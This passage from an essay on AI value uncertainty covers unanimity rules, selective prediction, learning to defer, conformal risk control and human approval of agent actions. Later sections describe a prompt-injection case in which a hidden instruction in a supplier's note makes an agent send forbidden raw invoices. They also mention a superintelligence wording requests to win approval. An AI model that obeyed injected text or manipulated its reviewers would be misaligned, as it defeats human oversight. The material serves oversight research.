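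This objection is much weaker against a unanimity rule than against the Pareto condition. A unanimity rule is meant only to avoid overriding anyone, and building the bridge overrides neither the cynics nor the sentimentalists, who all understand the bargain. A problem arises when a system treats their agreement as evidence of shared values. A system that concluded everyone wanted modernisation might next propose a plan that ends the old life without making anyone more comfortable, and the sentimentalists would lose badly.

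Mongin also shows that unanimous beliefs can be wrong even when people reason well. Suppose an urn holds one white ball for every nine black ones. Two people each privately draw a ball and put it back, and both draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each gives a 90 per cent chance that the number of white balls drawn is odd. An observer who hears both answers can infer that both drew white, so the number is even. The two people would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. An AI that consults people separately would often be in the observer's position, so it should let them see one another's answers before it relies on their agreement.

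### Settling for less than unanimity

The simplest way to relax unanimity is to require only a supermajority. If 100 parties each independently accept 95 per cent of options, all 100 accept about 0.6 per cent of options, at least 95 accept about 62 per cent, and at least 90 accept almost 99 per cent. But the same ten parties may object every time, so a minority that always votes together can lose on everything it cares about.

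Polis, an online tool for collecting opinions, measures approval across groups. It sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, then roughly multiplies the share of each group that agrees with a statement. Suppose one group has 900 members and another has 100. If 95 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one support a statement, it has 87.5 per cent support overall but scores only 0.19. A statement that 80 per cent of each group supports scores 0.64, so it ranks higher despite having less support overall. The score depends on how the software draws the groups, and it does not protect a minority scattered across both.

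In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, looked for principles that people with different world views could accept, each for their own reasons. He drew on the political philosopher John Rawls, who called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's leading candidate was human rights, which thinkers in the African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have defended.

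Under Mongin's definition, an overlapping consensus might be spurious, because its members agree for different reasons. His argument has less force here than in the bridge example, where the modernisers and traditionalists hope for opposite results. A believer who thinks torture offends God and an atheist who thinks it violates autonomy both want no torture. But a principle people agree on may not settle a new case. Supporters of the grief pill could appeal to a right to health, and its opponents to human dignity.

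### How much people agree about AI

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants in the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on the online platform Polis. Polis identified two opinion groups, which still agreed on most statements. The researchers turned statements with high support in both groups into a set of principles. About half of these overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written for its own model.

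That is encouraging for approval across groups but is only weak evidence of unanimity. If 95 per cent of 1,000 people support a statement, 50 people still don't. The participants also came from one country and voted mostly on general rules, which get more agreement than particular cases do.

Discussion can increase agreement. In *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported tests of the Habermas Machine, a system built on language models. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question. The system drafts several possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks one by a simulated vote. The members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of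 the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points. But a system that selects for endorsement may favour wording so vague that people accept it for opposite reasons.

In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave on contested questions. Participants largely agreed with the company's existing rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI decided which rules to change. It changed some, but rejected a proposal to allow political content tailored to individuals.

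People agree less about whether to build superintelligence. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64 per cent said that developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it is proven safe and controllable. That majority would not meet a two-thirds requirement.

### Who counts and who can block

Any rule of this kind must specify whose values count, and people cannot decide that by unanimous vote without already knowing who may vote. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, recommends counting all living humans. It does not call this ideal, but says it is the obvious default that people who disagree could settle on. Animals and other beings would count through the living people who care about them, or who would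 care if they knew more. Where people disagree about fundamentals, the AI would look for shared principles for handling disagreement. The page also considers the question a distraction for now, because nobody can yet reliably give an AI any particular goal.

Counting others only through living people's concern for them gives them no veto, so in the grief treatment example, the digital copies of the mourner's mind would depend entirely on that concern. Counting everyone directly is also difficult. Yudkowsky pointed out that an infant's wishes, extrapolated only from its mind at six months, might not include growing up into a human adult. He therefore preferred to start with the combined wishes of everyone now alive and let the result decide whether to include chimpanzees. He argued that a collective process can later hand power to individuals, but one that starts by giving each individual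 their own wish cannot later become collective.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Dennis, who thinks that he should own the world and that any other arrangement is unfair. Strict unanimity would let Dennis block everything. Yudkowsky instead asks what general policy people would recommend if they could not mention their own names. Nobody in that position would advise the system to listen to claims like Dennis's.

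This test excludes selfish demands but not sincere extremists. Suppose one party in 100 believes all medicine defies God's will and rejects 99 per cent of what the medical AI proposes. At most 1 per cent of the proposals can then pass, even if the other 99 parties all agree. Rawls faced a similar problem and limited his consensus to views he considered reasonable, which requires someone to decide what is reasonable.

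If a new drug needs acceptance from only 95 of 100 people, one person who opposes all medicine can't block it, and no one has to judge that person's objection. But if the drug would spread through the water supply, the same rule would also overrule five patients with a rare condition that makes the drug deadly to them. To protect those patients and still overrule the opponent of all medicine, the system has to judge which objections are legitimate, and people disagree about that too.

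## Selective prediction and learning to defer

Worst-case choice and unanimity are rules for when a system should abstain, but neither assigns a penalty to abstaining. Since the 1950s, statisticians have worked out how a system should weigh that penalty against the penalty for mistakes. Their theory of selective prediction, in which a system may decline to answer, is precise enough to serve as a template for value questions if its assumptions hold there.

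### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, including worn or smudged ones. He assigned a penalty to each kind of error and each refusal to answer, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected total penalty. In 1970 he described more generally how errors fall as refusals rise.

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and abstaining d. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average. The system should therefore answer only when 1 − p is no greater than d, or

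$$p \ge 1 - d.$$

If d is 0.2, the system answers when it is at least 80 per cent sure. It doesn't need to know p exactly. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. On a yes-or-no question p is never below 0.5, so if d is more than 0.5 the system always answers.

If a mistake is 100 times as bad as abstaining, d is 0.01 and the threshold rises to 0.99. A medical AI that is 97 per cent sure a dose is safe should then abstain, because 100 such answers would contain three mistakes, which are as bad as 300 abstentions. Unlike a "knows what it knows" learner, which must never be wrong, a system that follows Chow's rule accepts some mistakes so that it can answer more often.

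With the weights used earlier, only the attachment reading, which has weight 0.03, makes the grief pill unacceptable, so the pill is acceptable with probability 0.97. Under the rule, the system releases it if d is 0.2 and abstains if d is 0.01.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the probabilities exactly, which never happens in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that when the estimates contain errors, a separate threshold for each class gives a better trade-off than Chow's single threshold.

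### Risk and coverage

Two numbers describe how a system that may abstain performs. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its average error on those cases. If g(x) is 1 when the system answers case x and 0 when it abstains, and ℓ(x) is the cost of its answer, then in the notation of *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017)

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

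A hypothetical medical AI receives 1,000 questions. It has a 99.5 per cent chance of being right on each of 600 routine questions, a 90 per cent chance on each of 300 harder ones and a 60 per cent chance on each of 100 obscure ones.

| Questions it answers | Coverage | Expected mistakes | Selective risk | Total cost if d = 0.2 | Total cost if d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | – | 200 | 10 |
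| Routine | 60% | 3 | 0.5% | 83 | 7 |
| Routine and harder | 90% | 33 | 3.7% | 53 | 34 |
| All | 100% | 73 | 7.3% | 73 | 73 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here the risk rises from 0.5 to 7.3 per cent as the system answers questions it is less certain about. The system does best to skip only the obscure questions when d is 0.2, and to answer only the routine ones when d is 0.01.

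It can be hard to state d, for instance when mistakes and abstentions have different physical units. Designers can instead set a maximum risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy. The system ranks cases by expected error and answers those below a cut-off, sometimes choosing at random whether to answer cases exactly on it. It therefore only has to rank the cases correctly.

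Setting a target still implies a penalty d for abstaining. In the example, a risk limit of 0.5 per cent restricts the system to the routine questions, as any d between 0.005 and 0.1 would. Coverage targets are more dangerous on value questions. A designer who demanded 95 per cent coverage here would force the system to answer half the obscure questions, however unsure it was.

### Learning when a person does better

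Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every abstention. If abstaining means passing the case to a person, the actual loss depends on how well that person handles it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at spotting the unpigmented kind. A model that defers based only on its own uncertainty passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer.

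They call their solution learning to defer. It trains the model to reduce the errors of the model and the person together. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the system defers on case i and 0 if it answers. The training objective is to minimise

$$\sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i, \text{model}_i) + s_i\,\ell(y_i, \text{person}_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is the right answer and ℓ is the cost of a wrong one. Replacing the person's cost with a constant gives back the older problem of abstaining at a fixed price.

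Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that when all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the model to be right. This rule can defer where Chow's rule would predict, and predict where Chow's would abstain.

| Case | Model's chance of being right | Doctor's chance | Chow's rule with d = 0.2 | Learning to defer |
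|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpigmented melanoma | 0.70 | 0.60 | Abstain | Answer |
| Unusual rash | 0.95 | 0.99 | Answer | Defer |

Mozannar and Sontag tested their training method on small photographs of ten kinds of object. About 50 online workers had labelled each of 10,000 images, and the researchers simulated a typical worker by drawing at random from those labels. The simulated person was right 95.2 per cent of the time. The trained system classified about 52 per cent of the images itself, with 99.2 per cent accuracy, and deferred to the person on the rest, for a combined accuracy of 96.3 per cent. A rival method trained the classifier without regard to the person, then compared its confidence with the person's to decide when to defer. It classified 79 per cent of the images itself, and its combined accuracy of 95.1 per cent was no better than the person's alone. Learning to defer therefore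 raised accuracy by about one percentage point over the person alone and roughly halved the number of images the person had to label.

A system can be accurate overall and still harm one group. In another test, researchers measured how much more often a system for flagging offensive tweets wrongly flagged those written in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer, but 0.449 when the rival confidence method combined the classifier and reviewer. Later learning-to-defer methods handle several experts, experts who vary, and data that change over time, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites several of these methods.

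### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, gives a guarantee even when the model's probabilities are wrong. It returns a set of answers, C(X), that contains the right answer Y with at least a chosen probability:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

One common version starts with, say, 99 cases that have known right answers and were not used to train the model. The system scores each case as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If α is 0.1, the system takes the 90th-smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new case includes every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.3. The score of a new case of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so there is a 90 per cent chance that its right answer is in the set. A medical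 AI could act when the set contains one answer and abstain when it contains several.

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the guarantee holds for any model, but an inaccurate model generally produces larger sets. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the method therefore works best when designers already have a good model. The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely.

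The guarantee also holds only on average. If the set contains the right answer in 891 of 900 routine cases and 9 of 100 contested ones, the system meets its 90 per cent target but fails on nearly every contested case. Without further assumptions, no useful method can promise 90 per cent for each case, as *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes. The average can also overstate the accuracy of a system that acts only when the set contains a single answer. On yes-or-no questions, a set with both answers always contains the right one. If half the sets contain both, all the errors fall in the other half, so the system could be wrong in 20 per cent of the cases where it acts.

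### Systems that choose their own cases

New cases often differ from old ones, so researchers have relaxed the exchangeability assumption. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to old cases of kinds that have become more common. This requires knowing how much more common they are, and the right answer for each kind of case must not have changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) extends the method to models that use their training data to propose new cases, such as proteins to test. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers many rounds of such proposals.

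The system also has to choose how to behave, which creates a circular problem. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes it for self-driving cars. Pedestrians react to the car, so changing how it drives also changes the data its designers need to show that the change is safe.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy whose risk the designers already accept and a new policy that may perform better. It caps the new policy's probability of each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The method raises β step by step, reweights past records to estimate the risk at each step, and stops before the estimate exceeds the risk tolerance.

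For instance, a safe policy might give 2 per cent of patients a bold treatment that harms 30 per cent of those who receive it, while the routine treatment harms 1 per cent. A policy that gives the bold treatment to a share q of patients has a risk of 0.3q + 0.01(1 − q). If the tolerated risk is 5 per cent, q could rise to nearly 14 per cent, less a correction for limited data.

In a simulated biological sequence design task, more than 80 per cent of an uncontrolled system's proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. The new method kept the share of invalid proposals near whatever level the researchers set, and it slightly improved the best results when they allowed more than 60 per cent of proposals to fail. That tolerance would be far too high for medicine, but it shows that some caution can improve results by wasting fewer trials.

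Prinster and colleagues control risk on average, so a particular run could still pick a policy that is too risky. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the chosen policy's risk within the tolerance with high probability. They add a margin to every risk estimate, large enough to cover the worst underestimate among the candidate policies. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds and requires a finite list of candidates.

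### Testing the theory on the grief pill

All these methods count mistakes, so they need a correct answer for every case, and the grief pill may not have one. Designers can partly solve this by asking a different question, such as whether most people approve of the pill today. A survey can answer that, but the result doesn't settle whether to release the pill. A better solution is to make "unsettled" one of the possible answers, so that the system also abstains when it is sure that people are divided. Surveys can supply this answer for euthanasia, because people have had time to disagree about it.

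Learning to defer measures how often the overseer is right, which requires a separate source of correct answers. In the photograph test, the data set provided them. On value questions, designers may have only the overseer's answers. The overseer then counts as right every time, so the system defers on everything. If each question carries a penalty d, the method reduces to Chow's rule again, and the system asks unless it is at least 1 − d sure what the overseer will say. In the pill case, the system would thus learn to predict an overseer's guess. Designers could instead compare overseers' quick answers with a panel's verdicts after long discussion, and learn on which topics the two match. This works only where discussion produces a verdict.

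New cases also have to resemble old ones, though reweighting can correct for modest differences. If a new antibiotic comes from a known family, the medical records include a few related drugs that the system can count more heavily, but they include nothing related to the pill. Prinster and colleagues cap the new policy's probability of an action at β times the safe policy's, so if the safe policy never releases the pill, no value of β lets the new one release it. The method stays safe by excluding whatever the safe policy would never do, much as a conservative concept boundary does. The right answer may also change, because people who have taken the pill may no longer mind what they have lost.

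Recent work has made the most progress on relaxing the assumption that cases arrive independently of the system's choices. An agent that knows how likely it is to choose each action can use those probabilities to correct for its effect on which cases come up, but not for its effect on people's opinions. If a medical AI tells thousands of mourners about the pill, they may change their view of it, just as pedestrians change their behaviour around a car.

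The loss from abstaining also depends on the question that made the system abstain. On the welfare reading, withholding the pill gives up a gain of 30, but on the attachment reading it prevents a loss of 8. Franc and colleagues allow a target risk to be set instead, which removes the need to specify the loss from abstaining. But the system still needs correct answers to count its mistakes, and it must also decide how heavily to weigh a mistake that nobody can undo.

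### Searching where confidence is wrong

A search can find the rare option that the system overrates, just as it can find the rare dangerous object inside a concept boundary. Consider 1,000 possible treatments, each with a 90 per cent chance of being acceptable. The system's estimates of that chance are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.99, the system should reject every treatment. An estimate reaches 0.99 only if it is at least three standard deviations too high, which happens about once in 740 treatments. A system that judges one treatment will almost certainly reject it, but one that searches all 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. That treatment still has a 10 per cent chance of being unacceptable, ten times the 1 per cent that the threshold is meant to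 allow.

Prinster and colleagues likewise point out that choosing the boldest policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk the system has underestimated. Confidence in an option should therefore depend on how the system found it. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) observes that conformal sets for a designed protein take account of the design procedure, but the usual Bayesian probabilities depend only on the model and the data. A Bayesian system would be equally confident in a protein whether it was picked at random or found by searching through millions.

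A margin like the one Guo and colleagues propose can protect against this, but it must grow with the number of treatments. If the errors are independent, a margin of about 5 points gives 95 per cent confidence for one treatment, but the same confidence across all 1,000 requires about 12 points. No estimate can exceed 0.99 by 12 points, so the system would abstain on everything. Shrinking the margin from 12 points to 1 would require more than 100 times as much data.

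Such margins cover only random error, and more data won't reveal a consideration that every reading leaves out. A search also tends to find options that score well because of these omissions. If the medical AI could test its consolations on either volunteers or digital copies of the mourner's mind, all three readings would count any distress to the volunteers as a loss, but none would count the deletion of the copies. A system that maximizes the score would therefore choose the copies, possibly with high confidence.

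Designers can limit the number of options by having people propose them and the system only judge them. With ten proposals instead of 1,000, the chance that an overrated treatment passes falls from 74 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. This protection disappears if people use another AI to propose treatments and it keeps revising them after each rejection until one passes.

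## Asking a human before an irreversible step

Chow's rule weighs mistakes against abstentions, which makes sense if later successes can make up for an earlier mistake. A medical AI that kills a patient cannot make up for it by treating the next hundred well. Small risks also compound over a long task. If each step carries a 0.1 per cent chance of an irreparable mistake, a system has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without one.

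Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees work by trial and error, which fails when a mistake can't be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. An agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap with no reward forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which, no algorithm can guarantee that it avoids the trap. Researchers usually get round this by assuming there are no traps or by resetting the agent after each attempt. Kosoy points out that algorithms built for resets in general environments eventually enter every trap they meet. An agent can reliably avoid a trap only if it knows something about it in advance or can ask someone who does.

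### The chance of surviving every step

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask. At each step t it sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks an overseer. The overseer then shows what they would do, and the agent does it. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps is therefore the product

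$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

Regret is the overseer's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach 0 as the number of steps, T, grows. In ordinary online learning, an agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does well because its average loss is small, but here the total risk has to approach 0.

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the overseer's answers, so it needs a reason to apply an answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If π(x) is the overseer's action in situation x, then for some constant L,

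$$|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

In other words, reusing the answer for x′ in situation x changes the risk by at most L times the distance between the two.

### Why similarity alone is not enough

Even with this assumption, some problems force the agent either to keep asking or to fail. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. If there are far more sections than questions the agent asks, it has to guess in most of them.

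Similarity limits the risk each wrong guess adds, because the two actions are equally safe at the border between sections and can differ only slightly in the middle. With a section for every step, the wrong guesses would add too little risk to make catastrophe certain. The proof therefore uses fewer sections than steps but more sections than questions. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and an L of 1, the agent never asks in at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses wrongly about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess adds a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. The overseer, who knows the right action in every section, would certainly avoid it.

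### How an agent can ask less and less

The agent can do much better if it can learn how the overseer decides. Plaut and colleagues assume that the overseer's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal. For some classes, they also assume that new situations are not concentrated too heavily on a few cases.

Their agent gives each candidate policy a weight. At random moments it asks the overseer and reduces the weight of the policies that would have acted differently. Otherwise it picks a policy at random according to the weights and finds the nearest past situation in which the overseer took the action the policy proposes. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the overseer.

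The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much risk each mistake adds. The total risk is at most the number of mistakes times the most risk each can add. It shrinks as the task length T grows because the agent uses a stricter distance limit for longer tasks. The distance check triggers a limited number of questions, because each answer makes the surrounding region familiar and a bounded space has room for only so many regions. If situations differ in one feature, L is 1, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes in a million steps. Each adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk, for a total of at most about 1 per cent. The agent asks about 100,000 questions.

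The proof needs both assumptions. Without the similarity assumption, a single mistake could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even for some learnable classes.

A medical AI might have to decide whether to remove a growth or leave it alone. Its overseer has left growths of 4 and 6 mm alone and removed growths of 12 and 15 mm. The system asks the overseer before acting unless the overseer chose the same action for a growth within 1 mm of the new one's size.

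| New growth | Action the system proposes | Nearest case where the overseer did the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 mm | Leave | 6 mm | Acts alone |
| 12.8 mm | Remove | 12 mm | Acts alone |
| 6.5 mm | Remove | 12 mm | Asks |
| 40 mm | Remove | 15 mm | Asks |

The 6.5 mm growth is close to a known case, but the overseer did not remove the growth in that case, so it doesn't support removal. If L is 0.002 per millimetre, a mistake on a familiar case adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk. Once the overseer has removed the 40 mm growth, the system can remove one of 40.5 mm by itself.

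### Earning reward as well as avoiding disaster

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve little else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward when their actions have lasting effects. Some earlier definitions of success compare an agent with the best it could do from its current state, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as successful because nothing it does there makes any difference. Its definition instead compares the total reward that the agent and the overseer would each earn over T steps from the same starting state.

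The agent can do worse than the overseer by reaching worse situations or by acting worse in the situations it reaches. The proof bounds both shortfalls with the earlier result. Because the agent never observes payoffs, its guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption. The researchers can therefore treat the chance of moving into any given group of situations as a payoff, and conclude that the agent reaches good situations almost as often as the overseer does. Its average shortfall per step then goes to 0, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

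Both can fall very slowly. When situations differ in n features, the bound on the share of steps with questions shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With ten features and a million steps, the bound allows questions on about half the steps, and it doesn't fall to a tenth until around $10^{22}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that starting the agent with a set of past cases could reduce the number of questions. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of distance. They compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has built.

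### Learning which actions the overseer might take

Kosoy's agent decides when to defer to its overseer without using a measure of distance. It keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the overseer. For each stretch of time, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its probability and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action only if the overseer might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it lets the overseer act and learns from the result.

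The method is safe if the overseer never enters a trap, because any action they might take is then safe. The overseer must also have some minimum chance of taking the best long-term action, but can otherwise choose badly. A doctor who picks at random among three safe drugs would qualify, and the agent could learn which of the three works best. It can therefore do better than its overseer, as Cohen and Hutter's agent can with its mentor. According to Kosoy's bounds, if the agent plans over a horizon 10,000 times longer, it hands the overseer only about ten times as many actions, and its average shortfall drops to about a tenth.

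These bounds apply only when there are finitely many hypotheses, situations and actions. The agent also drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a cut-off, as worst-case methods do. Kosoy assumes the reward function is known, which determines what counts as a trap. A world in which everyone has taken the grief pill is a trap on the attachment reading but not on the welfare reading, so an overseer "who never enters traps" is not well defined here.

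### When two options look alike

Each reading of human values could have its own payoff function, with its own definition of a catastrophe. The guarantee that Plaut and colleagues prove would then imply that the agent does almost as well as the overseer on every reading for which similar situations carry similar risks.

The grief pill violates this condition on the attachment reading. Suppose the system describes drugs by their dose, their side effects and how much they relieve distress. The pill is then close to an antidepressant the overseer has approved many times. That similarity predicts the pill's score well on the welfare reading, but on the attachment reading the loss might be close to zero for a drug that dulls grief and very large for one that eliminates it.

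Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case in medicine. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they say, a better description of the spots would place the two far apart. Doctors could discover such a jump by following patients. But follow-up would not reveal where the loss jumps for drugs that dull grief, because no observation can show whether the welfare or the attachment reading is right. The designer of the distance measure therefore has to know in advance which difference people might contest.

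The system counts a situation as familiar only if the overseer has answered in it, so it cannot drift towards the pill through its own decisions, but the overseer's answers could still lead it there. For example, the overseer might be asked about 20 drugs in turn, each removing 5 percentage points more of a mourner's grief than the one before. An overseer who compares each drug only with the one before may approve all 20, including the last, which removes grief completely.

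Under the theorems, that would not be a failure, because they compare the agent with its overseer. If the overseer would release the pill, an agent that releases it has no regret. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have an overseer who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such person exists. No overseer has a record that could show they are almost always safe when choosing an option nobody has faced.

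### People approve most of what they are asked

The theorems also assume that the overseer answers the ten-thousandth question as carefully as the first. Developers can now test this because many people supervise AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools and often ask permission first. These requests usually have a right answer, such as refusing to let the agent delete a database, so they should be easier to judge than a new question about values.

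The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automatic check would replace most permission requests in the company's coding agent. Users had been approving 97 per cent of the requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and people may do better on their own projects, since the testers were not risking their own files. But the decline within a session shows that even willing reviewers become less careful as requests accumulate.

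Asking a human more often can make a system less safe if reviewers become less careful as requests accumulate. Suppose a cautious agent sends a reviewer 200 requests, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly, while a more selective agent sends 20, eight of them dangerous. If reviewers refuse 17 per cent of dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5 per cent after that, they stop on average about 0.8 of the cautious agent's dangerous actions and 1.4 of the selective agent's. Learning to defer could in principle account for a tired reviewer, but the theorems treat every answer as equally good.

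Some people stop answering approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was too uninformative to judge. One request, for example, named a routine-looking setup script but didn't show the code hidden inside it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had.

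### The wording and setting of the question

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the presentation of an approval request matters. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and it then asks to send the report to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool and the recipient are approved, but it does what the user prohibited. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of display, judged requests, half of which were unsafe.

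| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

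Giving reviewers more information helped a good deal. Whether organising it also helped is less certain, because the study was too small to rule out an adjusted difference of zero between the last two displays. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, they did no better with that display than with the log, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

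People also answer the same request differently depending on what came before it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the tasks it had been given. People who judged every action separately approved 40.3 per cent of these seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked them about the same seven actions, they approved 66.8 per cent of the requests. That figure leaves out actions blocked by "never" rules, and counting those as refusals lowers it to about 58 per cent. The study compared whole designs, so it cannot show which feature made people more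 permissive.

These differences arose without any attempt to persuade the reviewer. A superintelligence that wanted its plan approved could choose the wording most likely to get approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one defence: the automatic check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. This works less well with a human reviewer, who may be unable to understand a superintelligence's plan without an explanation.

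### Better questions, more overseers and silence

A reviewer who can't judge a whole plan, such as giving mourners the grief pill, may still be able to check parts of it, such as whether the pill is toxic, whether patients can stop taking it and whether they consented. But the invoice case shows that a forbidden plan can consist of acceptable parts, just as harmless cleaning products can give off toxic gas when mixed. Checking the parts also doesn't settle whether mourners ought to be without grief. Asking about the whole plan seems to make people more attentive. According to Anthropic, users rejected 39 per cent of its agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections probably reflect preferences about how to do the work, so they don't show that people detect dangerous plans.

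Designers can save the reviewer's attention for decisions that matter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. It blocks some, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a human. The grief pill is hard to sort this way because one patient can stop taking it, but a society that has forgotten how to mourn may not be able to return to its old customs.

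Adding overseers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each tester in Anthropic's experiment had caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands independently, matching the automatic check would have taken 16 testers, each with a veto. A person and the check together did little better than the check alone, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the check missed. Independent judgement would have caught about 16. Several overseers are also useful on value questions, because disagreement among them is evidence that the question is contested, which a single overseer's approval cannot show.

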